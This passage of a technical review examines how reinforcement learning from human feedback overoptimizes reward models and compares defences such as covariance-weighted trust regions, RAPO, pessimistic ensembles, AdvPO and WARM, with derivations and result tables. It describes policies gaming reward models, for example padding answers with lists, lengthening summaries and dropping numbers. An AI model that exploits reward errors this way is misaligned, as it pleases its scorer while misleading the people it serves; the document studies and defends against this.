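4. The chance that the gain is zero or negative is therefore Φ(−mean/standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio is largest when v(y) is proportional to (r*(y) − c*)/σ²(y), which is the direction that h = σ² produces.

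In general, the risk equals Φ(−z · cos θ), where θ is the angle between v and the best direction, measured using the geometry that Σ defines, and z depends only on the true rewards and the noise. The angle is zero for the covariance-weighted region.

The step length s drops out at step 4, so it doesn't affect the chance of a loss. A shorter step makes gains and losses smaller, but a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of fixed rewards, so a step that lowers the average reward at full length also lowers it at a tenth of that length. In Kakade and Langford's setting, by contrast, a longer step takes the agent into states its estimates don't cover.

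Suppose three responses start out equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction with h = 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Direction with h = σ² | −0.17 | −0.83 | +1 |

The directions are those a perfect reward model would give. With the Euclidean region, probability would move from A, the worst response, to C. The degradation risk is 17% because the score for A is so unreliable. With the covariance-weighted region, most of the probability would come from B, and the risk falls to 6%. But this safer direction gains only 1.17 in true reward per unit of probability moved, against 2 for the Euclidean region, so it gives up some reward even before anyone shortens the step.

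The theorem gives the lowest available risk, which may still be substantial. If all the errors in the example had twice the standard deviation, the minimum would be 21%.

With one prompt and only two responses, fine-tuning can only move probability between them, so every weighting carries the same risk, which is the chance that the reward model ranks the two wrongly. UWO, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the reward, can still change the risk because it can change the ranking. It lowers the risk if the worse response is more uncertain and raises it if the better one is.

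The two remedies differ mainly in how they treat uncertain responses. Pessimism lowers their probability, whereas the weighted trust region keeps it near its old value, limiting decreases as much as increases.

### The 2025 version and its closed form

In Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the corresponding theorem compares a covariance-weighted region with a Euclidean one, but gives the cautious policy a smaller radius. Every policy that the cautious method may choose is then also open to the plain method, and a reader could suspect that the cautious policy is safer only because it moves less. The proof itself shows otherwise. The two risks come out as

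- plain: Φ(−‖r*‖² / √(r*ᵀ Σ r*))
- cautious: Φ(−√(r*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r*))

and neither formula contains a radius.

The smaller radius does affect other measurements. In a simulation from the same paper, the plain method's returns had 16 times the variance of the cautious method's when the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, and 1.5 times when they ranged from 3 to 10. The benefit evidently grows as the error variances become more unequal. But a shorter step in any direction narrows the spread of returns, so if the simulation used the theorem's radii, some of the reduction in variance came from the shorter step.

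The 2025 paper also gives a formula for the ideal policy when the KL term is weighted by variance:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/(βσ²(y)))

This is not the solution of the problem it is meant to solve. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

R(y) − βσ²(y) · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − μ = 0

and therefore

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((R(y) − μ)/(βσ²(y)) − 1)

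In ordinary RLHF the variance term is the same for every response, so the factor containing μ is a constant that cancels in the normalisation. Here μ is divided by a different variance for each response, so it must be kept. Without it, the answer depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons cannot determine.

Take two equally likely responses and β = 1. Response A has a reward of 1 and a variance of 1, and response B has a reward of 2 and a variance of 4. Adding the same constant to both rewards should change nothing:

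| Added to both rewards | A's share, published formula | A's share, exact solution | A's share, centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | 67% | 40% |
| 0 | 62% | 67% | 40% |
| +10 | 99.97% | 67% | 40% |

The exact solution is stable, but it favours A, the response with the lower reward. The logarithm is negative for any response whose probability has fallen, so the variance-weighted penalty raises the objective when the policy makes uncertain responses less likely. If A and B had equal rewards, A would still get a probability of 74%. Near the reference policy, this term acts on the reward exactly as UWO does with λ = β. The 2025 objective, solved exactly, is therefore partly a pessimistic reward and not just a trust region.

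### From the theorem to RAPO

The last column of the table uses the score that Banerjee and colleagues adopted in the 2026 text:

S(x, y) = (R(x, y) − c_x)/σ²(x, y)

Here c_x is the average reward of the responses to prompt x, with each response weighted by 1/σ². Adding 10 to every reward also raises c_x by 10, so the scores stay the same. In the example c_x is 1.2, so B scores higher (+0.2) than A (−0.2). A response whose reward is very uncertain gets a score close to zero, which does little to raise or lower its probability under the policy.

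This score, S, is the covariance-weighted direction written as a reward. In principle, a developer can use it to get the theorem's result with whatever trust region her software already has, if she adjusts the score to match. She would leave S unchanged for a Euclidean region and divide it by π_ref for the small-step KL region.

Neither works for text, because the probability of a whole response is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. The Euclidean constraint multiplies each sampled term by this product, which Banerjee and colleagues note is rounded to zero in single-precision arithmetic even for a hundred tokens. Dividing by π_ref makes the scores so unequal that the least likely response in a sample would determine almost the whole update. When Banerjee and colleagues compared sixteen responses to each of 97 prompts, the log-probabilities for a prompt typically spanned 56 nats,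 a factor of about 10²⁴ in probability.

RAPO (Risk-Aware Policy Optimization) therefore pairs S with the ordinary KL penalty and loses the guarantee. It also ignores correlations between errors on different responses, because the ensemble gives no estimate of them. When the policy produces only one response per prompt, c_x would equal that response's reward and the score would always be zero, so RAPO uses one average for the whole batch. This approximation is accurate only if the prompts in a batch have similar rewards and variances.

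Even without these compromises, the theorem would not cover language-model training, because its small-step condition requires a radius below a multiple of the square of the smallest response probability. For real responses, that limit is smaller than any number the computer can use.

### Simulations with known rewards

Both papers introduce their argument with a bandit example built to illustrate it. A bandit is a one-off choice among several "arms" whose rewards the chooser knows only approximately. This one has three arms, and the worst arm has by far the most uncertain estimate. Starting from equal probabilities, a policy that ignores the variances of the estimates ends up worse than it started 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that uses them. The second figure presumably comes from a fitted curve or a formula, because the papers report 1,000 draws of the estimates, and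 0.15% of that is one and a half draws.

Banerjee and colleagues' larger simulations use 50 to 1,000 arms, standing for one prompt with that many candidate responses. The largest error variance can be up to 50 times the smallest. They draw the scores 2,000 times for each of ten problems and solve each optimization exactly. With equal starting probabilities, the degradation risks are:

| Method | 50 arms | 100 arms | 500 arms | 1,000 arms |
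|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or KL region | 16.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Covariance-weighted region | 5.5% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| UWO, λ = 0.1 | 16.9% | 19.8% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| UWO, λ = 1.0 | 29.1% | 33.0% | 26.3% | 19.7% |

The covariance weighting cuts the risk of ending up worse than the starting model from 16–19% to 5–7%. UWO makes almost no difference with the small weight and raises the risk with the large one. Banerjee and colleagues say the large weight "roughly doubles" the risk, which is close for 50 and 100 arms but not for 1,000.

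This setting is hard for UWO because the scores are right on average for every arm, and the steps are too small to concentrate the policy on arms whose scores are too high by chance. The penalty therefore has little overestimation to correct, and subtracting the variance mostly distorts the ranking. The result shows that pessimism is the wrong way to minimise the risk of degradation near the starting point, but it doesn't show how UWO performs after heavy optimisation.

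The advantage of covariance weighting depends on the arms having unequal variances and on estimating those variances well. If the variances are equal, the covariance-weighted region is identical to the Euclidean one. In a further simulation, the risk of ending up worse than the starting model was 3.4% with the Euclidean region and 0.8% with the covariance-weighted region. When the variances were estimated with an ensemble, the risk was 1.0% with twenty members, 2.3% with five and 5.2% with three, so a three-member ensemble was worse than ignoring uncertainty.

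A network cannot move its probabilities in every direction, because the same parameters affect many responses. The theorem extends to this case, where the best metric on the parameters is the one that Σ induces. In a simulation with eight arms and all seven independent directions available, the chance of ending up worse than the starting model was 0.8% with that metric and 9.2% with a Euclidean one. With only two random directions available, the chances rose to 15.0% and 17.7%. Limiting the directions therefore raised the risk more than switching to the Euclidean metric did.

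### Large steps and skewed starting points

Beyond the small-step threshold, some probabilities hit zero and the direction of the update starts to depend on the radius. At 25 times the threshold radius, most updates set at least one arm's probability to zero, but the measured risks were still within 0.2 percentage points of the formula's predictions. At 200 times the threshold, the measured risk was 9.9% for the Euclidean region, compared with a predicted 3.5%, and 2.8% for the covariance-weighted region, compared with a predicted 0.8%. The covariance-weighted region was still safer on average, but it was clearly riskier in one of the twenty problems.

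A skewed reference policy makes the KL region riskier. Banerjee and colleagues gave 100 arms starting probabilities proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so that the most common arm was 10,000 times as likely as the rarest. The Euclidean and covariance-weighted regions don't depend on the starting probabilities, so their risks stayed at 19.4% and 5.8%. The KL region's risk rose to 41.4%. Weighting the KL region by variance reduced this only to 37.4%, nearly twice the risk of the plain Euclidean region.

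This happens because the same change in probability uses up less of the KL limit for a common response than for a rare one. When the starting distribution is skewed, a few common arms therefore determine most of the update, however unreliable their scores are. This simulation should concern users of RAPO most, because language models have very skewed distributions over responses and developers normally train them with a KL penalty.

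### Exact tests on real responses

Banerjee and colleagues also ran the exact optimization on text. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 16 candidate responses to each of 512 prompts, and the policy only assigned probabilities to those 16. The rewards came from an ensemble of twenty scoring heads on one Llama-3.2-1B network. Each head in turn supplied the reward, and the disagreement among the other nineteen supplied the variance. A separate reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold reward.

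They flattened the reference policy so that the likeliest candidate was 1, 5 or 20 times as likely as the least likely. The table gives the share of cases in which the policy was no better than the reference policy:

| Method | Skew 1 | Skew 5 | Skew 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-weighted region | 23.5% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| RAPO | 23.5% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary reward with KL region | 29.2% | 30.2% | 31.8% |
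| UWO, λ = 0.1 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The covariance weighting helps on real responses and real reward-model errors, which need not be normally distributed, but much less than in the bandit simulations. Even the best method fails in nearly a quarter of cases. The heads were weak, matching the human preference on an average of 58.6% of held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The percentages are shares of 10,240 cases, each pairing one prompt with one head. The theory instead defines degradation risk as the chance that a policy gets worse on average over all prompts. That chance could be considerably lower, because independent errors would partly cancel across many prompts.

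RAPO matches the optimum when the candidates start out equally likely, but at a skew of 20 it has lost almost half of its advantage over the ordinary reward. A skew of 20 is only 3 nats, whereas the most and least likely of sixteen real responses typically differed by 56 nats. The candidate tests therefore cover much less skew than PPO training involves.

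## Experiments on whether reward-model ensembles stop overoptimization

Best-of-N sampling over thousands of responses and long PPO runs give a policy many more chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes than choosing among sixteen candidates does. Coste and colleagues, who brought WCO and UWO to language-model fine-tuning, tested them with both best-of-N sampling and PPO.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

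Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, using openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on human preferences. For each of 46,000 prompts, the starting policy wrote two responses and the gold model marked the better one. In a second version of the dataset, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

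Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The team then optimized against a single model or against the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score (WCO), or its mean minus a multiple of its variance (UWO). Best-of-N used up to 12,500 samples, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

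In best-of-N with the 44-million-parameter models, the gold score never started to fall under WCO or UWO, and it did so under the plain mean only with noisy labels. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold score's zero point, which comparisons cannot determine, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the UWO answer higher than a single model's answer on 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference.

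So caution raised the final score, although one might expect it to lower it. With noisy labels, this happened because the single-model runs had typically passed their peak by 12,500 samples, so a method that avoided the decline would finish ahead. Stopping the single-model run at its peak would have narrowed the gap, but a developer has no gold score for identifying the peak.

This doesn't explain the gain with clean labels, where Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe with the amount of sampling they could do. The plain mean gained there too, even though it doesn't penalise disagreement. More likely, combining five models cancels some of their errors and ranks the responses more accurately. Some of the apparent benefit of pessimism therefore comes from using five reward models.

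In PPO, the penalty itself seems to matter more. With noisy labels, the gold model preferred each ensemble's answers to a single model's answers this often:

| | 7-million-parameter reward models | 1.3-billion-parameter reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, mean | 57.7% | 72.3% |
| Best-of-N, UWO | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, mean | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| PPO, UWO | 59.0% | 63.1% |

UWO beats the mean by 7 or 8 points in PPO and by at most 4 in best-of-N. The PPO figures vary by about 3.5 points depending on which single model is used for comparison.

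In PPO, WCO and UWO stopped overoptimization only when combined with a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. Without a KL penalty, performance still declined under WCO. WCO uses the lowest of five scores, which can be too high only if all five are, so the policy must have found responses that every member overrated.

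The penalty kept the policy closer to responses on which the models agreed. With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance increased about 2.5 times when PPO optimised the mean reward, but by only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The exact value of λ made little difference.

Validation loss would not have shown in advance which single reward models were safe to use. The one with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. This is a practical reason to use several reward models.

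Randomly reversed labels are a favourable test for an ensemble, however. The errors aren't consistently biased towards long answers or a confident tone, as human annotators' errors can be, so the five models have little reason to make the same mistake on a new response.

### Different pretraining, different errors

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. In a third task, the reward model scored summaries of news articles on whether the articles supported them.

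They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would share its errors. To test this, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each run used a different random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

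The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones identified the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more when used to choose among many summaries. When one of them picked the best of 64, it scored its pick 2.21 points above an average summary. That gain was 89% as large when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and only 76% as large when scored by models from different runs. A developer who checks a reward model against others from the same pretraining run will therefore underestimate how much it overrates the summaries it picks.

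The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. One ensemble member might therefore score every answer to some prompt two points lower than the other members do, and so always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

They compared ensembles of five that differed in their pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. In best-of-64 with the 3-billion-parameter models, it preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy in these shares of cases:

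- single reward model: 85.3%
- different fine-tuning seeds, mean score: 87.3%
- different pretraining seeds, mean score: 90.0%
- different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation: 89.5%
- different pretraining seeds, lowest score: 88.3%

Here averaging accounted for the whole gain, and the two cautious rules slightly reduced it. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules beat the mean by a percentage point or less.

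Reinforcement learning put the ensembles under more pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies roughly to convergence at several KL weights. With the smallest reward models, the assistant policies got these average scores from the larger T5 judge:

| Reward | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
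| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

At the lowest weight, the score collapses for the single model and for ensembles whose members share their pretraining. It declines less for ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. Subtracting the members' disagreement helps slightly when they share their pretraining and hurts when they don't. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores for both kinds of ensemble are still improving at a weight of 0.01, while the single model's score has begun to fall, from 2.32 to 2.25.

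### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the trained policies wrote, and found habits that no ensemble had prevented.

After training with the assistant ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists. Annotators had shown no particular preference for lists, which appeared in about 8% of both the answers they preferred and those they rejected. Three of the five individual reward models also led to heavy use of lists.

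The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. Annotators had only slightly favoured length and copying, but training exaggerated both preferences. The news summaries became shorter and less specific, and they left out numbers because this avoided numerical errors. Ensembles helped little on the news task, and varying the pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because the same simple strategy could score well with every reward model.

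A penalty on disagreement misses all of these habits because the ensemble members agree about them. Reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree most about answers with nearly equal scores, where a small change in the weights changes which answer scores higher. On answers far from the training data, they may all extend the same trend and agree even though no data supports their scores.

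Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call for uncertainty estimates that measure how far a response lies from the preference data. Like Coste and colleagues, they found that an ensemble beats a single reward model, but they were more doubtful that it can eliminate overoptimization. Whether it can depends on how much of the error the ensemble members share, and the label errors in Coste and colleagues' experiments were random.

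### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take up a lot of memory during PPO, and few developers can pretrain a network five times. An ensemble needs fewer resources with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained network and trains small matrices that adjust it. Several reward models can then share one frozen network.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ensembles of five this way in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. For a 7-billion-parameter network, the trained matrices amounted to 1.25% of the parameters. But the five members were too alike to give useful uncertainty estimates. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training and then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones.

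Zhai and colleagues therefore trained the members to differ. They stacked one matrix from each member into a single tall matrix. If the members are identical, the stack has no more independent rows than one member does, and the number rises as they diverge. Counting independent rows is hard to optimize, so training instead increases the nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values, relative to its overall size. The policy then received the reward

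mean score − β₂ · (disagreement − average disagreement so far)

where disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' scores and β₂ sets the strength of the penalty. They kept a separate KL penalty as well.

On Reddit summaries, with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four random seeds, the policy overoptimized when trained on the mean of this diverse ensemble but not when trained on the penalised reward. Both policies used the same ensemble, so the difference came from the penalty rather than averaging. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that penalising uncertainty itself helps, though the reward model had only about 350 million parameters.

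The penalised policy also beat ordinary RLHF on an assistant task, but it is less clear that the penalty was the reason, because the policy's reward was also more accurate. The diverse ensemble identified the preferred answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the single reward model in ordinary RLHF. Zhai and colleagues warn that their penalty can be too conservative about good answers close to the training data.

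Putting several scoring heads on one network, as Banerjee and colleagues did for their tests on sixteen candidates, uses even fewer computing resources. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than multiple heads in a direct comparison.

### An uncertainty estimate from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispensed with the ensemble. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, e, and its last layer multiplies these by weights to produce the score. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty as

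b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M adds up the products e·eᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the overall scale. If the training responses often had large values for some feature, M is large in that direction and the uncertainty is small. A response with an unusual combination of features gets a high value. This comes close to the distance-based estimate that Eisenstein and colleagues wanted, and it works with a reward model that a developer already has.

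The formula can underestimate uncertainty about comparisons. It treats a feature as well covered if many responses had it, even if both responses in every pair had it equally. Such pairs provide no information about that feature's weight, as Zhu and colleagues' two-response example showed. The derivation also assumes an infinitely wide network.

AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), the method built on this estimate, penalises the policy as a whole rather than each response separately. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, an adversary picks the plausible set of last-layer weights least favourable to the policy. Suppose the weight on "formal tone" could be anywhere from −1 to +1, and a policy gives formal (+1) and informal (−1) answers equally often. Penalising each response separately would take one point off both kinds of answer. AdvPO takes nothing off this policy, because any single weight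 that lowers the score of one kind of answer raises the other's by the same amount.

AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as the answers annotators preferred. The adversary's weights apply to both the policy's responses and the references, so the policy loses reward only for differing from the references in ways whose reward is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues first used gold models with 13 billion parameters and proxies with 7 billion, reversed 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, while AdvPO kept it high. They then trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. They had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts conflicted or the result was a tie, three people voted instead. The table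 gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; nearly all the rest were ties.

| AdvPO against | Assistant, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Separate penalty on each response, same uncertainty estimate | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
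| LoRA ensemble | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |

The references account for much of the large win on summaries. When PPO had references too, the lead fell from 57 points to 16. With 100 posts, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. The policy that penalised each response separately had no references, so that comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of a single adversary either.

AdvPO had another advantage, because Zhang and colleagues chose its final checkpoint partly by checking that uncertainty had stopped rising, but chose PPO's by reward alone. Each reward model in the ensemble was also less than half the size of AdvPO's, to keep the total size similar. The LoRA ensemble performed poorly, in contrast to Zhai and colleagues' results, so how well these ensembles work may depend heavily on how they are trained.

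### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models, then merge them into one by averaging their weights. The models come from runs with different training settings, according to Google DeepMind's slides on the method. The policy then trains against the merged model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

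Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that performs badly, because the same parameter can have a different function in each. According to *WARM*, averaging works for its reward models because they share their pretraining, which keeps their fine-tuned weights "linearly mode connected", meaning that points on the straight line between two models also perform well.

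The merged model gives one score and no measure of disagreement, so the method is closer to using an ensemble's mean than to pessimism. It also cannot use the variation between pretraining runs, which helped Eisenstein and colleagues most, because models from different pretraining runs don't meet its condition for merging. Ramé and colleagues report that the method was effective for summarization. In a passage that Montti quotes in *Search Engine Journal*, they acknowledge that it does not remove every bias in the preference data.

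### What a gold reward can and cannot show

Researchers can use a gold reward to score every response at every step, which is enough to test whether a method limits exploitation of a known error.

A higher gold-model score does not show that people would like the result. The gold model was also trained on human choices and may have learned the same shortcuts as the proxies. If both give too much weight to people's slight preference for long summaries, doubling a summary's length raises both scores and counts as an improvement. When the gold model also labels the training data, as in Coste and colleagues' design, the experiment treats its mistakes as correct.

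Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own evaluation, where the T5 judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models it was judging. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare answers from the trained and starting policies. These comparisons showed more overoptimization in the reinforcement-learning runs than the T5 scores had, but ensembles still beat single reward models.

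Zhai and colleagues' assistant experiment has a similar weakness. Its gold model was trained partly on the proxies' dataset, and at 3 billion parameters it was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter proxy. They chose it because it was trained on more preference data.

A person can easily see some of the errors. Coste and colleagues print answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained with a single reward model keeps repeating that the airport is a major hub. The WCO and UWO policies improve on this by avoiding the repetition, but WCO places the airport 43 miles away and UWO places it 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually about 14 miles south.

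*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a more rigorous test, in which crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. Because this test is slow and expensive, the researchers also split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to judge it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models started from networks pretrained on the same data, so the split-data test may have understated overoptimization.

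A study needs about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant preference when people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time. Tracing a curve like Gao and colleagues' would require about 800 comparisons for each snapshot of each method.

Coste, Eisenstein, Zhai and their colleagues all used models as judges. Zhang and colleagues also used human judges, but only where GPT-4 contradicted itself or declared a tie. If GPT-4 consistently favoured the same superficial features as the reward model, no person would have seen those answers. Zhang and colleagues also compared only finished policies, so we cannot tell from their test whether human approval had peaked earlier in training.

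## Repeated training runs that measure stability and average gain

A few training runs can show which method scored higher, but not how much the result would change if the developer trained again. Banerjee and colleagues expected that ordinary training may achieve higher reward when the reward scores are accurate, but that variance-aware training is less likely to make the model worse. For their 2025 paper, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version in each of seven settings, for a total of 1,120 policies.

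### Eighty runs of each method

The two versions differ in the KL term:

- ordinary: r − β · log(π/π_ref)
- variance-aware: r − β · σ² · log(π/π_ref)

Here σ² is the variance of the response's reward.

In one setting the policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its reward was the average of the scores from ten heads on one 2-billion-parameter network, and σ² was their variance. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward.

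The other six settings paired Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B with three general-purpose language models as judges. Banerjee and colleagues asked each judge to represent a diverse population and give a range, between 1 and 100, for how people would rate a text's aesthetic value. They used a random number from that range as the reward in training and the midpoint as the true reward in evaluation.

Each cell below gives the figure for ordinary PPO, then the one for the variance-aware version.

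| Policy and source of reward | Average true reward | Variance across policies | No better than the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten heads | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.076, 0.012 | 29%, 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21, 29.25 | 0.13, 0.04 | 48%, 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09, 33.06 | 0.18, 0.02 | 36%, 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97, 45.98 | 0.06, 0.02 | 18%, 6% |
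| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37, 28.36 | 0.05, 0.02 | 29%, 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12, 32.13 | 0.09, 0.02 | 39%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01, 46.00 | 0.05, 0.02 | 29%, 24% |

The variance fell in every setting, by a factor of 2.5 to 9. Banerjee and colleagues also report that all seven reductions in degradation risk are statistically significant, but only four are significant under the usual test for two proportions, with 80 policies per method. That test gives a p-value of about 0.19 for the drop from 48% to 41% and about 0.24 for each drop from 29% to 24%, while the published values are 0.03 to 0.04.

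The paper also describes the average rewards as statistically identical, but its test only failed to find a difference, so the variance-aware method may still reduce average reward. For GPT-2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.035 less reward under the variance-aware method to 0.095 more. Whether a loss of 0.035 matters depends on how much the policies gained from fine-tuning, which can be estimated from the table if the results are roughly normally distributed. The ordinary policies average 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and 29% of them are no better than the starting model, which puts the starting model near 0.16. The variance-aware figures give the same estimate. The policies therefore gained about 0.15 to 0.18, and the data are consistent with the variance-aware method reducing that gain by nearly a quarter.

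The same calculation for the other six settings gives gains of only 0.02 to 0.22 points on a 100-point scale. The Qwen policies probably gained so little because their learning rate was about 4,500 times lower than GPT-2's. These policies hardly improved under either method, so their results provide little evidence on whether cautious training is less aggressive.

The judges' rewards also lacked the kind of error that leads to overoptimization. Each reward was a new random draw from a distribution whose mean was the true reward, so the types of answer that scored high on average were good ones. The GPT-2 experiment had a flawed reward, but all 160 policies trained on the same ten heads, so the runs differed only in the randomness of training. In the theory, however, degradation risk comes from the randomness of the reward model.

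### Did the cautious policies simply move less?

A judge's range of 20 points has a variance of 20²/12, or about 33. With the same β, the variance-aware policy's penalty for the same change would be 33 times as large. A policy penalised this heavily will change little, so repeated runs will give similar results. The lower variance across runs could then have nothing to do with which responses were uncertain.

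For the runs with judges, Banerjee and colleagues used an adaptive controller, which lowers β when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is below a target and raises β when the divergence is above it. Both methods had the same target, 0.7 nats, which should have made their divergences similar, but Banerjee and colleagues don't report the divergences that the policies reached.

The GPT-2 runs are a fairer test. Banerjee and colleagues set β to 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-aware version, so that both would move about equally far. These values fit that aim, because the variance of the ten heads on chat answers averages a little over 4, and 0.05 × 4 is 0.2. If the average penalty was equal, the difference in results came from how the penalty was distributed over responses. This setting also has the second-largest fall in variance across runs and no sign of a lower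 average gain.

The small-step theory also gives reason to doubt that distance explains the GPT-2 result. In that theory, a shorter move shrinks the gain and the spread together, but in the GPT-2 runs the gain rose from about 0.55 standard deviations to about 1.6. A shorter move can lower the risk only if the later part of the move does harm, for example because the policy has passed the peak of the gold-reward curve.

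If training gains nothing on average, half of the policies will end up below the starting model, however small the spread between them. In the weakest setting, Mistral with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average gain was close to zero, so the risk stayed above 40% even though the variance fell by two-thirds.

Banerjee and colleagues also repeated the Qwen runs with narrower scoring scales. The ratio of the two variances fell from 4.5 on the 1–100 scale to 3.7 on 1–50, 2.6 on 1–20 and 1.8 on 1–10. They attribute this to the reward variances becoming more equal across responses, as their theory predicts. But a narrower scale also makes the variances smaller, which loosens the limit on how far fine-tuning can move the model, and this could also explain the trend.

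The 1–10 scale is more informative. On that scale, a range must be wider than about 3.5 points for its variance to exceed 1, so the variance-aware penalty may well have been the lighter of the two. The variance-aware results still varied less, although a ratio of 1.8 is only just above the 1.6 that Banerjee and colleagues needed for significance.

### RAPO across trust-region radii

For the 2026 version of the paper, Banerjee and colleagues instead varied the reward model between training runs and kept PPO's random seed fixed. As in the tests on sixteen candidates, one of the twenty heads supplied the reward for each run and the rest supplied the variance. They compared three rewards: the head's score, the RAPO score, and UWO, which is the head's score minus 0.1 times the variance. All three kept PPO's KL penalty.

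They trained policies with several KL targets for 3,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. For each trust-region radius they took the last checkpoint whose KL divergence was within the radius and compared its average gold reward on 128 prompts with the starting model's. The table gives the share of policies that were no better:

| Policy and method | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
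| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UWO | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
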